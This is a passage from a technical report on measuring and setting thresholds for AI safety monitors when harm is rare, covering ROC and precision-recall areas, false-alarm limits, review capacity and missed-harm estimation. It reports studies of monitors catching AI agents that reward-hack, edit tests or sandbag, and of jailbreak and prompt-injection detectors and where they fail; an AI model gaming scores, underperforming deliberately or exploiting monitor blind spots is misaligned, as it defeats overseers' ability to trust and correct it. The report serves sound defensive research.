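The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. For a random ranking, the area under this curve equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.0001 in the running example.

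Recall depends only on the harmful cases and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so adding more harmless cases of the same sort changes neither. Precision and F1 (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)) depend on both classes. The table shows one monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, on four test sets.

| Harmful share of the test set | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
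|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 98.9% |
| 0.01% (running example) | 0.9% | 0.02 | 99.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, goes up as the flags become nearly worthless.

### The debate over the two areas

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves mislead readers when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives instead of 1,000, one classifier's ROC curve stayed the same, but at the threshold where it found half the positives, its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

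They also retested software that searches genomes for microRNAs, a class of small RNA molecules. On a test set with about 14 negatives per positive, the specialised tool MiRFinder had an ROC area of 0.992, and the general tool RNAfold had 0.964. The gap in precision-recall area was much wider, with 0.945 for MiRFinder and 0.670 for RNAfold.

Many researchers concluded that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that it is wrong, and start by writing the two areas in the same form:

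ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − harmless share × average of (FPR(t) ÷ flag rate(t))

FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and both averages are over the harmful cases, with t set to each one's score. Dividing by the flag rate gives the most weight to false alarms among the highest-scoring outputs, where the flag rate is lowest.

Suppose the highest-ranked harmful exchange in the running example is in second place, just below a harmless one. Swapping the two raises the precision-recall area by 0.005. Swapping a harmful exchange in place 10,001 with a harmless one in place 10,000 raises it by at most about 0.00000001. Either swap raises the ROC area by about 0.00000001. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general and conclude that people should choose between the two areas based on which mistakes matter, whatever the class ratio.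 They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are much worse than misses, and the ROC area when misses are serious or when it is unknown how serious each mistake is.

They also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the precision-recall area helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the second. Results on four real data sets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and closer to the theory where prevalence differed more. For a monitor, the groups could be topics. A company that selects monitors by precision-recall area may get one that is better at flagging a common harm, such as harassment, but poor at flagging a rarer one, such as help with biological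 weapons.

Researchers still disagree about whether the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the ROC curve because its baseline does not change with the class ratio. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, call the precision-recall area particularly informative under imbalance. One of their detectors has an ROC area of 0.702 and a precision-recall area of 0.180, so readers could judge it quite differently depending on which number they see.

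McDermott and colleagues make the stronger case about comparing models in general, but neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area suits a deployment monitor well. A monitor usually operates at one threshold, and both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use. False-positive rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the ROC plot's width, so a monitor could have an ROC area of 0.999 and still catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The advice to use the ROC area when misses are very harmful depends on the threshold being low in those cases. A company may consider misses very harmful and still be unable to review the 9,999 false alarms that a 1% false-positive rate produces in the running example.

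*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out that the area under the precision-recall curve rewards keeping the share of flags that are false low at every level of recall, whereas some users need the highest recall possible while keeping that share under a cap.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A more useful measure is recall at a false-positive rate the company could tolerate. The table gives this recall for three of the classifiers Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated, computed from the score distributions they specify. The first two have the same ROC area.

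| Simulated classifier | ROC area | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor early retrieval" | 0.80 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| "Good early retrieval" | 0.80 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| "Excellent" | 0.98 | 75% | 46% | 24% |

In the running example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, the first classifier would probably find none of the 100 harmful exchanges, the second would find 18, and the third would find 46. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the third would find 24 with 100 false alarms, a precision of 19%.

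Recall should be measured at a false-positive rate low enough to be realistic for live traffic. A classifier with 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate raises about 50,000 false alarms per million exchanges. Recall at 5% also does little to predict recall at 0.05%, since the curve between the two can have almost any upward-sloping shape. An evaluation should therefore report recall at several false-positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and plot these rates on a logarithmic scale so that the low end is visible.

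Evaluators should also use one threshold for all kinds of harm, as a live monitor normally does. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests detectors of reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model games its score instead of solving the problem. With a single threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate, one detector caught 92% of shortcuts overall, but only 71% in the subset where the model could edit the tests.

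### How many harmless cases a test needs

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If a test of 6,000 cases produces no false alarms, the rate is probably below 0.05%, but that could still mean 500 false alarms per million exchanges. One false alarm in the 6,000 would raise the limit to about 0.08%.

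Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more harmless cases than bounding it. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a count of 25 false alarms has a standard error of 5, or 20%. At a true rate of 0.05%, 25 false alarms would take about 50,000 harmless cases. Cutting the standard error to 10% would take about 200,000. Many exchanges from one user give a less precise estimate than the same number from different users, because a monitor that misjudges one of a user's exchanges may well misjudge the others.

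A company with live traffic can get these numbers with little work by running the monitor silently on 50,000 random exchanges and having someone read the 25 or so that it flags. Nobody has to read the others, because almost all of them are harmless. Outside researchers rarely have such traffic, and their test sets are often much too small to measure the rates that matter.

Labelling errors limit how much a larger test set helps. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 recorded runs of AI agents on software and research tasks. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 of the runs were benign. Even if a monitor flagged none of these, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. Another 8,229 runs are presumed benign, but METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. If those 6% are misbehaviour that the labelling missed, a monitor that catches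 80% of it will appear to have a false-positive rate of nearly 5%, even if it raises no false alarms. METR sensibly reports its monitoring results on the reviewed runs only.

### Harmless cases that look harmful

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. In the Google DeepMind results described in the previous section, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of harmless security questions. A test that mixed the two could produce any rate in between, depending on the proportions. If security questions made up 1% of traffic and ordinary short prompts made up the rest, the overall rate would be 0.44%, and the security questions would cause about a third of the false alarms.

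Which negatives are hardest depends on the task. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) argues that the hardest negatives for a reward-hacking monitor are honest failures, where an agent's score overstates its progress because the agent made mistakes. Kezendirane built a task in which an agent could inflate its score, for example by removing unfinished orders from its list, and labelled each run by replaying it. The test had 14 runs with attempted exploits, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes.

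With one prompt, a small monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 4 of the 14 exploits and flagged no honest failures. With another, it caught 13 exploits but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures and 4 of the 9 successes. Testing the second version only on obviously successful work would have missed most of these false alarms. In a larger follow-up with a different agent, the monitor flagged failures only modestly more often than successes, so its errors were not confined to the difficult cases.

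A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 and flagged 1 of the 35 failures. The 95% interval is 39% to 84% for its recall and about 1% to 15% for its false-positive rate. The study is evidence that the stronger model separated the two groups better, but it is not enough to predict how many false alarms a company would have to review.

A benchmark's main score can also leave out informative negative examples. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark used to test commercial and open-source misuse detectors in early 2025. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten with jailbreak techniques. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. General-purpose language models did better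 when simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

Most of the specialised detectors flagged anything written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, so they had apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks instead of harm. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts encoded in base64, a simple way of writing text as other characters.

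The BELLS score weights recall on jailbreak prompts at 25%, recall on plain harmful prompts at 25% and the false-positive rate on plain benign prompts at 50%. It omits harmless questions in jailbreak templates because the template makes their status ambiguous. That is defensible for a ranking, but those negatives showed what the detectors had learned. The score is also poorly suited to rare harm. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to zero would remove all 9,999 false alarms in the running example, yet it would improve the score only as much as two extra percentage points of recall on plain harmful prompts. The test also has only 330 benign prompts, too few to reliably measure a rate below 1%.

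### A self-harm detector outside its training domain

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector built at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, with posts from a forum about suicide as positives and posts from a forum for teenagers as negatives. They tested it on held-out posts and on 20,000 prompts and responses logged from real use of language models. The rates they report imply that 89 of the 20,000 were positive. The last column gives results after retraining.

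| | Reddit posts | Logs, original detector | Logs, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share | about 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

Zhang and Ren describe the original detector as almost unusable because of false refusals, but their figures suggest that the real deterioration was in recall. The detector missed 57 of the 89 positives in the logs. If its recall and false-positive rate had stayed at their Reddit values, it would have found about 85 positives and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of 20%. Its actual precision was higher, because most of the harmless text had nothing to do with teenagers' troubles and was easy to classify correctly. The lower prevalence of positives in the logs is enough to explain the fall in precision.

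Zhang and Ren proposed two causes, the broader range of topics in the logs and the difference between human and machine writing, and ran five experiments on causes and remedies. To test the second cause, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. They take this as proof that machine-written text is different, and report that more than 98% of the paraphrases were close in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure. But one of their examples omits about half the post, including the writer's loneliness, so missing content may explain some of the drop in recall.

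To fix this, they ran the original detector over the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. In the logs, false alarms fell from 74 to 18 and recall rose to 93.3%. A two-class version, which used the log examples as its only negatives, had 95.5% recall and 28 false alarms.

These gains are large, but the benchmark overstates them because the new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, and the benchmark kept only cases on which all five annotators agreed, which removed the ambiguous ones. It is also unclear why adding harmless examples recovered so many missed positives. The experiment is good evidence that adding harmless examples from live traffic helps, but weaker evidence that a company should expect 93% recall.

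A detector's score on one model's output may not carry over to another model's. One detector that Luo and Gowda trained on output from a small Qwen model had an ROC area of 0.95 on output from a larger Qwen model, but 0.52, close to chance, on output from Google's Gemma.

### AI auditors reading agents' logs

METR used MALT to test how well language models detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The best monitors had ROC areas of 0.96 and 0.91, and caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at a 5% false-positive rate. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

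OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a best detection rate of 98% for reward hacking, and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If both figures refer to a 5% false-positive rate, about 1 log in 30 contained misbehaviour. At the running example's prevalence, the same auditor would raise about 50,000 false alarms for 98 real catches, or about 510 per catch.

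Recall may also be lower on live traffic than in the test. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the test leaves out cases that none of these methods could find. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that METR had instructed to sabotage their work, and mentions of the instructions were then edited out of the models' reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that the frequency of labels in the data does not show how common the behaviour is.

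Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating the average rate of misbehaviour. The second conclusion holds only if misbehaviour is fairly common. With 1,014 benign runs, a measured false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Per million logs, that is an uncertainty of almost 7,000 false alarms, which is far too large for 98 real catches to be detectable in the total number of flags.

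### Converting a published score

Recall and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold carry over to live traffic under label shift, meaning that prevalence changes but the harmful and the harmless exchanges each keep the same distribution. The base-rate formula from the first section then gives the live precision. If a report gives only precision and the class ratio of its test set, the conversion is

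live odds that a flag is right = test odds that a flag is right × (live odds of harm ÷ test odds of harm)

The self-harm detector had 98.1% precision on a test set of Reddit posts, about half of them harmful. That is about 52 correct flags for every false one. If only 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 190 false flags for every correct one, a precision of 0.5%.

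The same formula converts each point of a precision-recall curve, but the area under the curve can't be converted on its own, because curves of different shapes can have the same area. F1 can be converted only if the report also gives precision or recall. The ROC area needs no conversion under label shift, but it can't be used to predict the number of false alarms at any threshold.

Label shift is a strong assumption, and it did not hold for either class with the self-harm detector. A company can replace the published false-positive rate with its own by running the monitor silently on random traffic. Suppose a monitor with a published recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags only 0.2% of live traffic, or 2,000 exchanges per million. If 100 of the million are harmful and recall is still 90%, 90 flags are correct and precision is 4.5%. If recall has dropped to 36%, as the self-harm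 detector's did, 36 flags are correct and precision is 1.8%.

Reading all 2,000 flags would measure precision directly, but not recall. A monitor that catches 36% of 100 harmful exchanges and one that catches 90% of 40 both produce 36 correct flags.

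## Setting the threshold from costs, prevalence and review capacity

A company can set a monitor's threshold using the costs of the monitor's errors, a limit on false alarms, or the number of flags its reviewers can read. The first method requires a trustworthy probability of harm for each exchange and a cost for a missed harm, while the other two require neither.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

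Suppose an exchange has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any classifier that outputs probabilities. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.1%. If a miss costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%, which equals the prevalence in the running example.

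Elkan advises measuring all costs from the same baseline. A review costs $5 whether or not the exchange is harmful, so the cost of a miss in the formula should be the harm minus the $5 the company saved by not reviewing. The correction is tiny here but matters when an action costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount of the payment, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, a bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%. A monitor can likewise have a lower threshold for help with biological weapons than for insults.

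Nobody knows the cost of a missed harm to within a factor of ten. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters in the running example when a review costs $5. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow normal distributions with equal spread, far enough apart for 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Recall | Exchanges to review |
|---|---|---|---|
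| $500 | 1% | 70% | 1,100 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 88% | 7,400 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 96% | 35,700 |
| $500,000 | 0.001% | 99% | 122,000 |

A company minimizes its expected cost by using the average of the plausible costs, which depends mostly on the highest values. If the four costs in the table are equally likely, the average is about $139,000. The threshold is then 0.0036%, and reviewers would have to read about 64,000 exchanges.

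Underestimating the cost of a miss is also more expensive than overestimating it. If the company assumes $5,000 when the true cost is $500,000, it loses about $5.2 million per million exchanges compared with the best threshold. If it assumes $500,000 when the true cost is $5,000, it loses about $0.5 million. Uncertainty about the cost of a miss therefore favours a low threshold when a false alarm costs only a review, but that threshold may create far more reviews than the company can handle.

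### Correcting scores for a different prevalence

The cost rule needs true probabilities, whereas a classifier trained on balanced data produces inflated ones. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction, which in odds is

corrected odds = odds from the score × (live odds of harm ÷ training odds of harm)

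A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. With balanced training data, the training odds are 1 to 1, and at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the live odds are 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, so the exchange has about a 1% probability of being harmful. An engineer can convert the threshold instead of the scores. On this classifier's scale, a threshold of 0.1% becomes 0.91, and a threshold of 0.01% becomes 0.50.

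King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe the same correction for political scientists who study wars, which are rare among pairs of countries. Researchers collect all the wars and a small sample of peaceful cases, fit a logistic regression, and then subtract an offset from its constant term. For balanced data and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the offset is 9.2, the same as in logit adjustment.

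If the engineer kept suspicious negatives in the training data at a higher rate than ordinary ones, the correction to the log odds must vary with the kind of exchange. The method of Wang and colleagues adds the natural logarithm of the rate at which the engineer kept harmless exchanges of that kind. The log odds stay the same if the engineer kept all of them and fall by 6.9 if the engineer kept one in a thousand.

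King and Zeng also warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations, and they provide corrections. The size of the error depends mostly on the number of positives. In a simplified case where only the constant term has to be estimated, the estimated log odds are too low by about 1 ÷ (2 × number of positives), so the estimated odds are about 10% too low with five positives and 0.5% with 100.

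An error in the assumed prevalence throws off the estimated odds of harm by about the same factor. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.99 means a 9% probability of harm. When the prevalence is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores themselves. They correct the scores using the training prevalence as a first guess, take the average corrected score as the new guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

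They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on balanced classes. When 10% of the test cases were positive, the procedure estimated 14.7% on average. Using these estimates raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. But an error of 4.7 percentage points is 470 times the prevalence in the running example, so a monitor for rare harm needs a much better estimate.

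The correction is valid only under label shift, where nothing changes except the prevalence. In an example from King and Zeng that violates this assumption, a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in their willingness to see a doctor, so the model partly learns who goes to hospital. A company does something similar when it takes harmful examples from professional red-teamers and harmless ones from ordinary users. The classifier may learn to recognise red-teamers, and changing its constant term cannot undo that. King and Zeng suggest taking the negatives from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, which for a monitor would mean including the red-teamers' harmless exchanges. Attackers who adapt to the monitor also violate the label-shift assumption, as a later section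 explains.

Even under label shift, the correction requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities for the training data. Checking this near the threshold takes a lot of reviewing. If exchanges with a corrected score of 0.1% are harmful 0.1% of the time, reviewers would have to read 10,000 of them to find about ten harmful ones. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases well, and recommends finding their threshold by experiment.

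### A limit on the false-positive rate

Neyman–Pearson classification sets a limit on one error rate and minimises the other. For a monitor, this means choosing the threshold that gives the highest recall while keeping the false-positive rate below, say, 1%. The threshold depends only on the scores of harmless exchanges, so the engineer can set it without knowing the prevalence or the cost of a miss.

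If this threshold is set so that exactly 1% of a sample of harmless exchanges score above it, the true false-positive rate can still exceed 1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrate the problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold on each in this way, with a 5% limit. About half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

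Their solution is to allow fewer false alarms in the sample. Suppose r of n harmless exchanges score above the threshold. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the limit is at most the chance of seeing r or fewer false alarms in n cases when the true rate equals the limit. The engineer picks the largest r for which this chance is below 5%. The sample must exclude exchanges used to train the classifier.

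Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a procedure that keeps the average of an error measure below a limit, as long as the error can only rise or only fall as the threshold moves. For false alarms, the condition is

(false alarms in the sample + 1) ÷ (sample size + 1) ≤ limit

The table compares the three rules for a sample of 1,000 harmless exchanges and a limit of 1%.

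| Rule | False alarms allowed in the sample | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the limit in the sample | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% |
| Neyman–Pearson with 95% confidence | 4 | 3% |

Conformal risk control keeps the false-positive rate just below 1% on average over many possible samples, but a company usually has only one sample and one threshold. The 46% chance of exceeding the limit is acceptable if a small excess does little damage. If the limit is strict, the Neyman–Pearson rule is safer, though its recall is lower.

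Strict limits also need large samples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that below a certain sample size, even a threshold with no false alarms in the sample cannot provide the guarantee. At 95% confidence, the 3 ÷ n rule from the previous section gives a minimum of about 300 harmless exchanges for a limit of 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. A company can draw the sample from live traffic without labelling it, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. The few harmful exchanges in the sample tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. This keeps false alarms below the limit but loses some recall, especially when the limit is close to the prevalence.

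An engineer can instead apply the conformal rule to misses, using a sample of harmful exchanges. Keeping the average miss rate below 10% requires at least nine such exchanges, and with only nine, the monitor must flag every one.

### Risk control while a response is being written

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, applies these ideas to responses as they are generated. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a single threshold. The paper sets this threshold either by conformal risk control or by a stricter rule that, like the Neyman–Pearson one, holds with high probability.

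They define a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe output. This matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe outputs will trigger at least one.

The simple monitor was compared with e-valuator, which is based on sequential hypothesis testing. After each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a bad output than for a good one. It raises an alarm when this ratio passes a limit, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. A second version sets the limit from additional data. Both versions require a separate classifier for each step, while the simple monitor needs only one number.

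Schirmer and colleagues used three data sets:

- MATH contains mathematical problems, which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved correctly 90% of the time and Mistral-7B 26% of the time.
- Anthropic Red Teaming contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard was the verifier.
- FineHarm contains single exchanges, and the verifier was a small model fine-tuned on the data set's own training examples.

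The simple monitors kept false alarms within the limit on all three. The original version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, gives approximate results for conformal risk control and e-valuator at a 20% limit.

| Data | Bad outputs caught, single threshold | Bad outputs caught, e-valuator | Share of output before the alarm, single threshold | Share before the alarm, e-valuator |
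|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did about as well as the sequential test except on red-teaming conversations, where it caught far fewer bad outputs but raised its alarms earlier. It probably missed more because a series of moderately suspicious turns raises no alarm if none of them crosses the threshold alone. The difference between FineHarm and the red-teaming data suggests that the quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The false-alarm limits are also much too loose for rare harm, since even a 5% limit would allow about 50,000 false alarms in the running example.

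The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states as a condition of the theorem. Exchangeability means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the whole set, as is true when all of them are drawn independently from the same source. A limit on false alarms requires only the harmless cases to be exchangeable, and a limit on misses requires only the harmful ones. Both guarantees therefore still hold when prevalence changes, but a new group of harmless users can invalidate the first, and a new kind of attack can invalidate the second.

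### Nominal and realised flag rates

We can check whether a threshold transfers to production traffic using the refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's classifiers. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the system with separate request and response classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

Both systems therefore interrupted fewer users than planned. The nominal rate was the same for both, but the realised rates differ by almost a factor of two, so a company cannot apply one conversion factor to every classifier. Part of the gap could be sampling error. If the calibration set had 10,000 conversations, for example, a rate of 0.1% would be only ten refusals, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. That range includes 0.073% but not 0.038%.

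The results do not establish the causes. The two systems used different classifiers and protected different Claude models, so their users may also have differed. The rates combine correct refusals with false alarms and do not measure recall. Production traffic may contain fewer suspicious requests than WildChat, or the classifiers may be less sensitive to harmful requests as they appear in production. In either case, the exchange classifier's threshold was higher than intended. Lowering it until refusals reached 0.1% would have added about 620 refusals per million exchanges, some of which might have prevented harm.

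Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in a tool's output try to hijack an AI agent. Thresholds with a statistical guarantee of at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. The guarantee assumes that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. If they had, the main probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing so many false alarms. The guarantee failed because this assumption was false, and more calibration data of the same kind would not have helped.

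*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure for monitors that compare an agent's text with known examples. The monitors' thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. On new harmless replies from different request templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 from the first model and 69 of 192 from the second. The stricter threshold also reduced the harmful cases caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

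A threshold's false-positive rate can drift even if the traffic stays the same, because a probe's scores change when the company updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false-positive rate, so a fall from 0.1% to 0.038% would count. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends testing jailbreak detectors on conversations with real users because curated prompts can differ substantially from them. A company can also reset the threshold using its own recent traffic, which requires no labels if the goal is a fixed flag rate.

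### Reviewing the highest scores

When people read the flags, their time often determines the threshold. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as

number of items × time per item ≤ available reviewer time

At six minutes per exchange, ten reviewers with 300 minutes each can read 500 exchanges a day. If the running example is one day's traffic, the company can rank the exchanges by score and review the top 500. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that sending more would make the reviewers more lenient and less reliable. The same argument applies to deliberate overload, since anyone can submit more requests but reviewer time grows slowly.

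*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that this method needs only a ranking, so calibration is unnecessary. The prevalence correction therefore does not change which exchanges the reviewers read.

The quota still implies a price for missed harm. With the score distributions assumed earlier, the top 500 exchanges include about 61 of the 100 harmful ones, and the 500th has a 2.4% probability of being harmful. Since reading an exchange costs $5, stopping there makes sense if a miss costs about $210. If a miss costs $5,000 and review prevents the harm, reading one more exchange prevents about $118 of expected harm, so the company should hire more reviewers.

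A fixed quota also hides changes in the amount of harm. If harmful exchanges rise from 100 to 1,000 in a day, 500 reviews can catch at most half of them, and the flag rate stays the same. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses this problem for thresholds that adjust automatically to keep the alarm rate constant. The adjustment that compensates for harmless drift also compensates for a slowly developing fault, so the alarm rate stays exactly on target. A company that reviews a fixed number of exchanges should therefore also track how many score above a constant threshold.

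### Blocking, escalation and human review

One score can trigger several actions, and each needs its own threshold because the costs differ. The following figures are invented for illustration and rest on three assumptions: an undetected harm costs $5,000, a larger classifier would catch 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, and a reviewer who reads an exchange after the user has received the response can prevent only a fifth of the harm.

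| Action | Cost if the exchange is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate to a larger classifier | $0.01 | $4,500 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Block the response | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| Send to human review afterwards | $5 | $1,000 | 0.5% |

Escalation has by far the lowest threshold because an unnecessary escalation only uses some computation and adds a short delay. This fits Anthropic's final system, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic but refused only 0.05%. The calculation ignores false alarms by the larger classifier, and including them would raise the escalation threshold somewhat.

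Human review has a higher threshold than blocking here because it comes too late to prevent most of the harm, even though a review costs less than a wrongly blocked response. If the company held the response until a reviewer had read it, the review would prevent all $5,000 of harm, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%, plus an allowance for the cost of making users wait.

The same reasoning affects the order of the review queue. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the probability of an error, how much harm a review can prevent, and what the review costs. In its test on wrong answers by language models, with reviewers able to read a fifth of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by error probability alone on one measure of users' exposure to errors. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about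 which types of error a reviewer can act on. For a monitor, the choice of ranking matters most when harms differ greatly in severity. An exchange with a 1% probability of a preventable $50,000 harm should come before one with a 20% probability of a $500 harm, even though the second is more likely to be a correct flag.

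## Estimating missed harm when most traffic is never labelled

When reviewers read only flagged exchanges, a company can measure its monitor's precision but not its recall. In the running example, the ten misses would stay hidden among 989,911 unread exchanges. To estimate the number of misses, the company has to have some unflagged exchanges read, and the estimate depends heavily on how it picks them.

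### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy or another definitive test mostly for patients with a positive screening result, so the patients who get the definitive test are not a representative sample of everyone screened.

Suppose reviewers read every flagged exchange and 100,000 random unflagged ones, and find one harmful exchange among the unflagged ones. The table shows the error rates the company would calculate from the reviewed exchanges alone.

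| | Reviewed exchanges only | After correction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recall | 98.9% | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Flagged exchanges make up 1% of traffic but 9% of the reviewed sample, which inflates both the recall and the false-positive rate. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that selective review does not distort the harmful share within each group, flagged or unflagged. Multiplying each share by the full size of its group gives

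recall = (flagged × precision) ÷ (flagged × precision + unflagged × harmful share of unflagged)

In the example, one harmful exchange in 100,000 scales up to 9.9 misses in 989,911.

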